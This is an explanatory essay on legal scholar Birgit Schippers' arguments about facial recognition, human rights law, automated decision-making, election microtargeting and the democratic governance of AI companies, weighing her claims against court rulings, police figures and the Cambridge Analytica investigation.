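# Birgit Schippers on artificial intelligence, democracy and human rights

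## Schippers' career and the ideas her arguments rely on

Birgit Schippers is a political theorist turned legal scholar at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. She writes about how artificial intelligence affects human rights and democratic politics. Since 2018 her main subjects have been facial recognition, the control of technology companies, and disinformation aimed at selected voters. Throughout this work, she argues that AI can harm individuals and also damage the political life people share, so the public needs control over those who build it and those who use it.

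She put the claim most briefly in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Democratic Governance* (2019), an opinion piece for the US news site The Globe Post. Schippers calls the fear that machines will take over the world misplaced and worries about a more immediate problem. Campaigns can send each voter a different message tuned to that voter's fears, and the electorate then loses the shared information it needs to argue about the same things. She calls what is lost the "common world", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Hannah Arendt.

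### From feminist theory to technology law

Schippers received a diploma in political science from the Freie Universität Berlin in 1994 and a doctorate in politics from Queen's University Belfast in 2005, according to her profile at the University of London, where she held a visiting fellowship in 2026. Her thesis was in contemporary feminist theory, and she built on it in books about the philosopher and psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva (2011) and the philosopher Judith Butler (2014). She then edited collections on human rights and on international ethics, and wrote about drones and autonomous weapons. During those years she taught politics at St Mary's University College Belfast. She told the Irish expert directory Women on Air that her courses there covered human rights, global justice and international ethics.

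Schippers moved into law late in her career, receiving a master's degree in the subject from Queen's in December 2022. By April 2023 she was signing evidence to Parliament as a member of Strathclyde's Centre for Internet Law and Policy. She is now a senior lecturer in Strathclyde's law school. In March 2026 she became an adviser to a joint project of the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute on the governance of biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their bodies.

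Her staff page at the University of Strathclyde lists three research questions: how AI affects groups with protected characteristics, such as sex or race; how it affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law; and how lawmakers can design rules that are ethical, lawful and based on best practice in international human rights law. Under the second question she singles out rights that people exercise together, such as assembly and association. These rights connect the theorist's claim about shared political life to human rights law, because one person's right to march is worth little if nobody else marches.

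### How much weight her texts can bear

Most of what Schippers wrote on AI before 2021 is short and meant for general readers. *Face recognition technology* (2018) takes up two pages of the Irish magazine eolas. *Facial recognition* (2019), written for The Conversation, a site where academics address the public, gives ten reasons for worry, with about a paragraph on each. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Politics* (2020) fills four pages of the magazine Political Insight. These pieces are good evidence of what she thought and when, but much weaker evidence that she was right, since a paragraph has room for an assertion and a link or two, and seldom for an objection. An interview with her in eolas, *Facial recognition technology* (2020), goes into more detail, but a journalist chose and arranged the quotations.

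The University of Strathclyde lists two book chapters she published in 2025 as peer-reviewed, one on gender and discrimination and the other titled *Online Disinformation, Microtargeting, and Freedom of Expression*. The second is her longest argument on AI and politics, at 25 pages and more than a hundred footnotes. In it she concedes awkward facts that an opinion column could leave out, including the lack of good evidence that disinformation has swung elections.

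In April 2023, Adam Molnar, Danielle Thompson and Schippers submitted evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about software that employers use to monitor staff. They argued from case law, but their aim was to persuade the committee to recommend a moratorium, and the submission gives the views of all three. For many of Schippers' talks, only the title is publicly available. The title of one from October 2026, "The (f)utility of a human rights-based approach to AI regulation", is not enough to establish whether she has changed her mind.

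### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. It compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer strangers but miss more of the people the operator is looking for, and lowering it does the opposite. Better software reduces this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the threshold, which determines who bears the errors.

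*Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, an introduction from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, distinguishes two easily confused uses of the technology. Verification makes a single comparison, such as checking whether a traveller matches the photograph in a passport. Identification searches a database to find out who somebody is. Schippers is referring to verification when she tells eolas Magazine that a face can work like a password, although people can't change their face as easily as a password.

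Live facial recognition, the use that has caused most of the argument over policing, identifies people in the street in near real time. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told a UK Parliament committee that police put up a camera in a public place, the system scans everyone who walks past and checks each face against a watchlist of stored face images, and officers can follow up the alerts. The system therefore also checks people in whom the police have no interest.

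Searching many faces also creates more chances for error. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons and that the watchlist holds 10,000 faces. Each passer-by is compared with all 10,000, so about one in 1,000 sets off a false alert. If 50,000 people walk past, officers can expect about 50 false alerts. If ten people in that crowd are on the list and the system spots them all, about 50 of the 60 alerts are still wrong, although the software has correctly ignored 99.9 per cent of the innocent people it scanned. A police force and its critics can therefore both accurately quote very different error rates, because one side measures false alerts as a share of the people scanned and the other as a share of all alerts.

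### Provided, observed and inferred data

The arguments about elections depend on a different technique, microtargeting, which means sending tailored messages to small groups chosen by analysing personal data. In her 2025 chapter, Schippers follows the UK's data protection regulator in sorting this data by origin. Provided data is what people supply themselves, for instance by posting a political opinion on social media. Observed data comes from tracking what people do, often through cookies or tracking pixels, which are tiny invisible images used to detect when someone has opened a page. Inferred data consists of characteristics that nobody has stated or recorded, which analysts estimate from correlations in the first two kinds of data.

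An imaginary voter, Anna, lists her age and town on her social media profile and has joined a group that wants to save the local hospital. This is provided data. A tracking pixel adds observed data by recording that she reads articles about waiting lists and skips the ones about party leaders. A campaign's model then produces inferred data by comparing her with thousands of people whose voting intentions are already known. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she is undecided and identifies health care as the subject most likely to sway her. The campaign files Anna under "undecided, health" and shows her an advertisement about hospital closures, while her neighbour gets one about immigration.

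Anna never told anyone that she was undecided, and she may not be. The campaign does not need to be right about her in particular, because the advertisement is cheap and the model only has to be more accurate than guessing across a large group. Anna has little chance of correcting the estimate because she does not know it exists.

Schippers' usual example is Cambridge Analytica, the company that worked on Donald Trump's social media campaign in 2016. She writes in Political Insight that the firm used data from more than 50 million Facebook users without their knowledge or consent, and analysed their profiles for personality traits and likely voting intentions. Whether such profiles change many votes is contested.

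### Two European legal systems

Schippers argues from two bodies of law that outsiders often confuse. The first is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has the final say on its meaning. The second is the law of the European Union, which has 27 members and its own Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The United Kingdom left the Union on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the Council of Europe. British police must therefore respect the Convention, but they are not bound by the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. In *The ECJ and the ECtHR*, Frank Cranmer complains that politicians who should know better still miss the distinction between leaving the Union and leaving the Council of Europe.

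The two systems also differ in whom they bind. People can bring cases in Strasbourg against states but not against companies such as Facebook, whereas EU regulations can have horizontal effect, meaning that they bind companies and other private parties directly. The Convention can still reach private conduct through the state. In their evidence on workplace monitoring, Molnar and colleagues rely on *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, in which the Strasbourg court held that states must have a legal framework to protect employees' privacy at work. An employee whose government has neglected this duty can bring a case against that government.

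Schippers' writing relies mainly on four Convention rights. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the court interprets "private life" broadly enough to cover personal data. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. Article 11 protects freedom of assembly and association. Article 14 forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, so a claimant has to invoke it together with one of them. The numbering differs in the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, where Article 8 concerns personal data and Article 11 concerns expression.

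Schippers tends to insist on considering the whole set of rights. At a conference on digital policing, she said that the focus on privacy was significant but that smart technologies affect a wide range of rights, according to Holyrood's *Human rights at risk in AI revolution, experts warn*. In the 2020 interview she went further and said that one could not name a single right that facial recognition does not affect. This broad claim is harder to defend than the list of four.

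### The test for interfering with a right

Articles 8, 10 and 11 each grant a right in the first paragraph and set conditions for restricting it in the second, so none of these rights is absolute. Under Article 14, the test is instead whether a difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable justification.

Under the *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, applicants must show that their complaint falls within one of the interests that the article protects. This focus on individual applicants suits a man whose face the police have scanned much better than it suits an electorate that has lost its common world. The court can rule on a larger scale, as it did in a 2024 judgment on climate change which held that states' duties extend to future generations, but it has made no comparable ruling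 on democratic debate online.

Once the court finds an interference, it asks whether the measure was in accordance with the law. A statute or other rule must authorise the measure. That rule must be public and clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may act, and it must contain safeguards against abuse. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court had strong doubts about Russian provisions that allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", a phrase that could cover almost any judicial proceedings. It required detailed rules on the scope and use of facial recognition, and considered safeguards even more necessary when the recognition is live. A measure that fails this test violates the Convention, and the court need not examine it further.

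The government must next show that it was pursuing one of the legitimate aims listed in Article 8, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Governments nearly always meet this requirement.

The hard part is deciding whether the measure was "necessary in a democratic society". "Necessary" means more than useful but less than indispensable. The state must be answering a pressing social need, and the interference must be proportionate to the aim. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life*, a guide for officials, illustrates the whole test with *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. Police had taken DNA samples and fingerprints from people charged with offences, and kept them after the suspects were acquitted or had their charges dropped. British law allowed this, and preventing crime was a permitted aim, but the United Kingdom lost because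 its blanket power to keep the samples made no exception for people who had been cleared.

Much of the dispute over facial recognition is about how far that reasoning extends. In her Conversation article, Schippers wrote without qualification that the technology violates necessity and proportionality. Before agreeing, a court would want to know who may go on the watchlist, what the police are looking for, how long the cameras run, and whether a narrower search would have been enough. *S. and Marper* is the best support for her position, because the judges objected to the indiscriminate reach of the power itself. But they were judging a particular set of rules, and a police force can change its rules and keep using the technology.

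## Facial recognition, surveillance and automated decisions

Schippers begins her December 2018 article, *Face recognition technology*, with the technology's mistakes. Police software matched football fans to the wrong people, and in an American test, members of Congress were matched to strangers' arrest photographs. She then turns to "mission creep", a worry she takes from the law professor Woodrow Hartzog that cameras will spread from one public place to the next and people will come to take being watched for granted. At this stage she asked for effective oversight of the police and their suppliers, and denied that this made her a Luddite.

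In August 2019, Schippers listed ten reasons to worry about facial recognition in The Conversation. Blanket surveillance came first, and inaccuracy had dropped to seventh. By 2020 she also doubted the technology's benefits, telling eolas Magazine that she did not see it as a useful tool for policing, "quite the opposite", because it would damage relations between the police and the communities they serve. She wanted independently verifiable evidence that it fully complied with human rights and equality law, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. She described the growing movement for a moratorium but did not quite call for one herself.

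The ten reasons overlap and can be grouped into four arguments. The first is about authority. Most countries had no specific law on the technology, people had no chance to consent, and the police and companies compiled watchlists in secret. The second is about scale. The cameras check everybody, but Schippers holds that only the pursuit of serious crime justifies surveillance. Third, she predicts a chilling effect, in which people stay away from protests where they expect the police to identify them. The fourth is about error and unfairness. The software misidentifies people of colour more often, officers who trust it too much act on its mistakes, and police can aim it at migrants or at minorities they already over-police.

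Most of the public debate about facial recognition concerns accuracy, but greater accuracy would answer only part of Schippers' case. A system that never made a mistake would end the complaint about misidentification and most of the worry about automation bias, since every match would be right. Nearly all the other objections would remain. The police would still need legal authority. A perfect system would also follow people through a city better than a poor one, so a nervous protester would have more reason to stay at home, and police could pick out migrants with complete accuracy. *Countermeasures* (2022), a study of biometrics by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly concludes that better software may fix unequal error rates without stopping anyone from using it to over-police marginalised communities.

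### The Cardiff and Congress figures

South Wales Police used facial recognition around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. Schippers writes that 2,297 of the 2,470 "images captured", or 92 per cent (93 when rounded correctly), were false positives, which leaves 173 correct matches. BBC News, in *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, calls the 2,470 "potential matches with custody pictures", so they were alerts rather than all the images the cameras captured. Schippers' wording would lead readers to think, mistakenly, that the software got nine in ten of all the faces it scanned wrong.

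About 170,000 people were in Cardiff for the match, though that is not the number who walked past a camera. If 100,000 did, the 2,297 false alerts would amount to about 2.3 per cent of the faces scanned, although they made up 93 per cent of all alerts.

Performance was still poor, with 13 wrong alerts for every right one. The chief constable said that officers had arrested nobody wrongly. The force blamed "poor quality images" from outside agencies, including the football body UEFA, according to Police Professional's *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*. If so, the watchlist images caused much of the problem, and a better algorithm would have only partly solved it.

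Her American example is a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. On those figures, the software was about two and a half times as likely to mismatch a member of colour as a white one.

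Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the threshold at the default of 80 per cent, whereas the company recommended 99 per cent for police work, as Biometric Update reported in *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. ACLU lawyer Jacob Snow replied in a 2018 statement that Amazon had changed its position within 48 hours. Amazon had a fair point about what its product could do when set up well. But a police force in a hurry may also leave the default unchanged, so the test is decent evidence for regulating the settings, though weak evidence that the technology cannot work.

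Schippers' third example is weaker. She cites the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini on software that failed to match her dark-skinned face against a database. Buolamwini's best-known demonstration was of software that did not detect her face, and her later study with Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify faces by gender. Both exposed bias, but neither measured how often a police system identifies the wrong person.

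### What the police can now show

The technology has improved greatly since Cardiff. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the same period. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about one alert in a hundred was false. Neither figure includes wanted people whom the system scanned but failed to recognise.

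Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met called the imbalance statistically insignificant and the sample very small. The sample is small, but chance seems an unlikely explanation. Even if 40 per cent of the people who passed the cameras were black, roughly three times their share of London's population, and everyone were equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black only about once in 80 such years.

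Racial disparities in false alerts may come from the watchlist rather than the software. The Met cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the software balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds the force uses. But false matches tend to occur between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many black faces will produce more false alerts for black passers-by, an effect that a laboratory test of the algorithm would not detect.

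The police argue that no officer can memorise thousands of wanted faces, and that the cameras find people who would otherwise stay free. The strongest evidence comes from Croydon in south London, where the Met piloted fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. According to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, and images of people who did not match were deleted.

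These results weaken two of Schippers's claims. She wrote in 2019 that people could no longer do anything in public without the state knowing about it, but a system that discards non-matches does not give the state that knowledge. She also said flatly that the technology is not useful to the police, which is hard to maintain given hundreds of arrests a year. Her remark about community relations holds up better. The Met says that 80 per cent of Londoners support its use of the cameras, but a citywide average is weak evidence of opinion in neighbourhoods where people already distrust the police.

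The benefits vary widely by place. Crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent against the previous year, but without a similar district for comparison, this does not show that the cameras caused the fall. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Even in Croydon, the cameras checked about 2,700 people for each arrest. Whether that is proportionate depends on how much a momentary scan harms an innocent person, and on whether those harms add up.

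Greater accuracy also changes the problem of automation bias. Officers in Cardiff soon learned to doubt the system because it often raised false alerts. An officer who sees only one false alert in six months has good reason to believe the next alert, and an innocent person it identifies may find it harder to convince anyone that it is wrong.

### The courts and the problem of small intrusions

In 2018 Schippers mentioned *Bridges*, then a pending case against South Wales Police over facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, complained that cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also produced a deficient data protection assessment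 and had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

This supports much of what Schippers wrote about weak rules and bias, but Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and refused to give it more weight because the cameras had also scanned thousands of other people. Schippers' argument depends on the opposite view, that watching a whole crowd affects public life in ways that can't be found by examining each person separately. The court's approach makes sense for compensating an individual but works badly for deciding what kind of public space a country should have, since enough negligible intrusions could cover everyone.

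Purshouse and Campbell (2021), in *Automated facial recognition and policing*, correctly predicted that the ruling would let police carry on after minor amendments. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court has since examined the force's policy and found that it complies with human rights law and has clear and effective safeguards. This seriously weakens the claim that the technology inherently violates necessity and proportionality.

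The European Court of Human Rights gave more weight to the chilling effect in *Glukhin v. Russia*. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a persecuted activist. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and then used live cameras in the metro to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notice. The European Court found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression, and accepted that using such technology against peaceful protesters could deter others.

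*Glukhin* strongly supports Schippers's argument on protest. It is less useful for opposing police use of a camera in Croydon to find a man wanted for rape, since the Russian police were pursuing someone for the protest itself. It is hard to establish how many people stay away from protests because of British cameras. Schippers told eolas that evidence already suggested reluctance among younger people and ethnic minorities, but what people tell researchers they would do is an imperfect guide to whether they turn up.

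### Who may authorise live scanning

The EU has gone further than the British courts. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police can use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They need prior approval from a judge or independent authority, but in urgent cases they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Each member state that wants to use the exceptions must also pass its own law.

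This is close to Schippers's 2019 proposal to limit surveillance to serious crime, but the exceptions are still wide enough to matter. A government must build and maintain the camera network before it can use it in an emergency, and it then needs only an amendment to widen the list of crimes.

British police expanded their use of facial recognition before ministers promised a law to govern it. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread without specific legislation, and the government now partly agrees. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office called the existing rules a "vast patchwork" and announced a dedicated law for England and Wales. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and police could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. The announcement also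 mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

Under the plan, police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", with cameras only where officers believe wanted people could be present. In 2020 Schippers cited a similar standard from the data protection regulator, which also wanted the use to be time-limited. How much the plan restricts police depends on how "could" is interpreted, since a wanted person could be present in a busy town centre on any afternoon. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, supports the legislation but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he says that live facial recognition conflicts directly with fundamental rights. As of mid-November, ministers had not yet laid the bill before Parliament.

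Who is on the watchlist matters as much as where the cameras are used. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. These checks, which many people will think worthwhile, show that police use the cameras to supervise people as well as to catch fugitives. A law that lets each force choose the names would permit more of this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) would also cover other public bodies, which could either restrain the mission creep Schippers described in 2018 or give it a statutory basis.

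In 2020 Schippers welcomed a Scottish parliamentary committee's rejection of plans to invest in live facial recognition. Scottish police have still not deployed it. According to O'Sullivan's *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (2026), they are now giving it "active consideration", partly to deal with football disorder, and planned an internal demonstration for November 2026. Scottish ministers say any deployment is an operational matter for the chief constable, subject to data protection law, the Convention and a statutory code of practice.

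Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, wants the police to have access to the technology but thinks legislation is vital, because live use would otherwise fall outside his oversight. Webster goes further in O'Sullivan's *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (2026), warning that without an act of parliament, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate. Schippers' oldest legal complaint therefore applies more strongly in Scotland, where she now works, than in England. She can address such questions more directly as an adviser to the American and European law institutes' biometrics project. The two bodies draft non-binding principles that lawmakers can adopt.

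Schippers's argument from consent is weaker than her argument from legislation. Police rarely need a person's consent to look for a suspect, and a sign beside a camera van notifies passers-by but gives them little choice. A vote in parliament is a more plausible form of consent to a police power over everybody.

### Decisions without a human

In the eolas interview, Schippers connected biased software to a "right to human review" of decisions that affect people's lives. The closest provision in European law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions,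 the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

This is narrower than a general right to human review, and it does little about police cameras. Law enforcement has separate data protection rules, and a decision is not solely automated if an officer checks each alert before acting. Automation bias can lead the officer to accept alerts without real scrutiny. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

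UK law has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and dropped its general prohibition. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine in most cases, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People usually have to ask for that human intervention, after the decision has been made. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated when no human has had "meaningful involvement", so a clerk who merely presses a button should not count.

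Asking is harder for someone who depends on the decision-maker. In their 2023 evidence on workplace monitoring, Schippers, Molnar and Thompson relied on *Bărbulescu*, a case in which an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights faulted the Romanian courts for failing to establish, among other things, whether the company had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. A warning helps less when the alternative is to find another job. Article 22 might cover software that dismisses a worker by itself, but not software that records every keystroke and leaves the dismissal to a manager. This helps to explain why the three asked for a moratorium on the monitoring itself.

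In a 2025 talk, Schippers discussed the digital welfare state, meaning governments' use of data and automated systems to assess benefit claims and look for fraud. A Dutch case shows how her legal approach can work in this area. The Netherlands had a system called SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might be committing fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life, objecting that the system was too opaque for anyone to verify how it selected people. Unlike the judges in *Bridges*, the Dutch judges did not need to find one person who had been seriously harmed, because campaign groups had brought the case and the court examined the law as a whole.

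## Democratic control of AI and the companies that build it

Campaign groups could take SyRI to court because a government ran it under legislation that judges could examine. Companies that develop AI are harder to hold to account. In her April 2019 Globe Post article, Schippers called for democratic control over the people who design AI, profit from it and can use it against democratic politics.

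### The argument of 2019

Schippers starts with diversity, the standard remedy at the time. Research by Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble had drawn attention to systems that discriminate against people of colour, especially women of colour. In response, developers were urged to train face recognition on more dark-skinned and female faces, and companies to hire more people who were not white men. Schippers welcomes both steps but thinks they leave a structural threat to democracy untouched. She calls this approach "add color, gender, and stir", adapting an old complaint among feminist scholars about disciplines that "add women and stir", letting women in but changing nothing else. With a perfectly representative staff, Facebook might build fairer products, but it would still decide which political messages reach which voters.

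Schippers draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, who argues that AI can distort the infrastructure of democratic deliberation. Her examples of this threat are misinformation and microtargeting, and she blames microtargeting for destroying Arendt's "common world". In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt compared that world to a table, which brings the people sitting around it together and also keeps them apart. They see it from different sides, but they can argue about it because it is the same table. Schippers uses Arendt's phrase in a single sentence and leaves out the table, but the image helps explain why someone might object to microtargeting even when every advertisement is true, since my neighbour and I can't argue about a promise a party made to me if my neighbour never sees it.

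Canvassers have always talked to pensioners about pensions and to farmers about subsidies, and readers of rival newspapers seldom started from the same facts. The common world was fragmented long before Facebook, so Schippers's argument depends on AI having made the fragmentation much worse, and the column includes no measure of this change.

Schippers writes that election interference benefits from the "almost unfettered power" of the big technology companies and from surveillance capitalism, the business of recording what people do to predict and influence it. She also objects to companies sharing the data they harvest with the police. She doesn't want to do without AI, which she says can be a force for good. People now depend on it even when they criticise it, and she sees the choice as what kind of AI-mediated democracy to have.

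### Who would oversee the companies

Schippers wants "AI-literate, democratic institutions" to control AI and the companies that build it, with help from journalists, NGOs, academics and citizens. She also says regulation must tackle the wealth inequalities these companies create, both around their offices and globally. She doesn't explain how this relates to democracy, but one link is that a company much richer than its regulator can outspend it in court and in lobbying.

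Schippers's most concrete demand is stronger employment rights for technology workers, whom she regards as watchdogs. They are well placed for this role because an engineer can see a harmful product years before a journalist or regulator does. Google staff had protested against Dragonfly, a search engine project for China, and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google had given up both. Amazon staff had asked their company to stop selling face recognition to the police.

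Later events suggest that protest alone does not restrain companies for long. Amazon suspended police use of its software only in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. After Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Legal rights would have been harder for a change of management to undo, which supports Schippers' demand, though she does not specify which rights she means.

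She is no more specific about the institutions. In the column, she names no regulator and proposes no power to inspect a company's systems, fine the company or break it up. She also doesn't explain who should prevail when citizens and experts disagree. A short opinion piece has no room for a draft statute, but without these details "democratic governance" remains a set of values (equality, participation and accountability) that institutions with very different powers could all claim to hold.

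The investigation of Cambridge Analytica shows what such an institution would need. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had technical expertise and search warrants. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reports that its staff examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and reverse-engineered the company's methods. But the work took three years, several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and the company ceased trading before the investigation ended. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, about five minutes of its 2019 revenue. The regulator could understand the technology well enough, but it lacked speed and a penalty that would hurt. European data protection law has since raised the maximum fine to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

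### Cambridge Analytica after the investigation

In her March 2020 Political Insight article, Schippers asks whether democracy can survive AI. She opens with Cambridge Analytica, and the regulator's letter, published seven months after the article, supports part of her account. Her examples also include a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a real person), which she returned to in her 2025 chapter.

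The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends unless those friends had restricted sharing in their settings. Facebook estimated that the app collected data about up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz results and people's "likes" to model their personalities, and sold the output to Cambridge Analytica's parent group. The group matched it by name, date of birth and location to the records it already held on American voters. According to the ICO, the resulting database scored about 30 million voters on things such as party leaning, personality and how often they voted. The company could then target advertising at clusters of similar people.

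Schippers' figure of more than 50 million users was the early press estimate, which Facebook had already raised. Her point about consent still holds, because fewer than one in 200 of the people whose data the app collected had used it.

Cambridge Analytica's technology was less impressive than her article suggests. She writes of a "specifically designed algorithm", but the ICO found that the company mostly used common, freely available software, and saw nothing proprietary in its methods. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them and were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Staff privately worried that their bosses were overselling the product. The company claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought an exaggeration, and its sinister reputation probably comes in part from this kind of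 sales pitch.

Schippers' account fails on Cambridge Analytica's role in the Brexit referendum. In the Globe Post, she called the actions of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica in the referendum a textbook example of digital interference. The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party membership data, and that Kogan's data could not have been used there because it described American voters. Schippers is more careful in the opening of the 2020 article, which mentions a referendum "characterised by aggressive social media targeting" without saying that Cambridge Analytica did the targeting, although a reader could easily infer that it did.

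Defenders of the original story have a partial answer. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2020) fairly criticises the press for treating a letter of limited scope as a full acquittal. It also claims that informed inquirers had never alleged a link between the company and the Leave campaigns, which is too generous given what Schippers had written. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with Cambridge Analytica's parent group, placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave. It used data from Vote Leave to find other users who resembled the campaign's supporters, a standard Facebook service at the time. The regulator fined Vote Leave £40,000 and Leave.EU £15,000 during the wider investigation.

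The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of the data in the 2016 US presidential election but could not establish which data went into which campaign. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, had already written that "we may never know" whether anyone was unknowingly influenced to vote a certain way, in a passage the Society for Computers and Law reproduced in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). She also called digital campaigning a positive development, provided that voters can trust how parties use their data. Schippers' case for oversight depends only on a company being able to take millions of people's data and face little consequence. The scandal is good evidence of that, though poor evidence that the use of the data changed an election result.

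### From a Strasbourg hearing to a treaty

On 2 October 2019, Schippers spoke to the political affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians. PACE's *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019) summarises her remarks in two sentences. She said that AI can be highly unjust and discriminatory towards people from vulnerable communities, and that the two issues most in need of further examination were automated decision-making and the specific capabilities and politics of AI. Nemitz, whom she had cited in April, was blunter at the same hearing, saying he wanted to move from discourse to regulation.

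A year later the committee did ask for regulation, in the form of a "legally binding instrument", possibly a convention. Its reasons, which Schippers would recognise, included personalised political targeting and the manipulation of public opinion, according to PACE's *Committee calls for 'legally binding instrument' for democratic governance of AI*. The full Assembly adopted its texts in October 2020.

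The documents do not show that her speech led to this demand. Deborah Bergamini, the Italian parliamentarian who led the work, was already reporting on "the need for democratic governance" of AI when Schippers arrived, so the shared phrase is not evidence of who influenced whom. Governments had also set up an expert committee on a possible legal framework in September 2019, some weeks before the hearing.

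The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep AI consistent with human rights and try to stop it from undermining democratic institutions. They must also seek to protect people's "fair access to and participation in public debate" and their ability to form opinions freely (quoted in Bergamini 2026, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*). This is close to a legal version of the common world. Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty protects public debate as well as the individual applicant.

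The treaty is weak on companies. It binds only states, which must apply it to their public authorities and to private firms acting on an authority's behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks but can choose between imposing the treaty's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Social media platforms that sell political advertising, the companies that worried Schippers most, are not acting for a public authority, so they come under the looser rule. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, which excludes much of the cooperation between companies and security agencies that she criticised in 2019.

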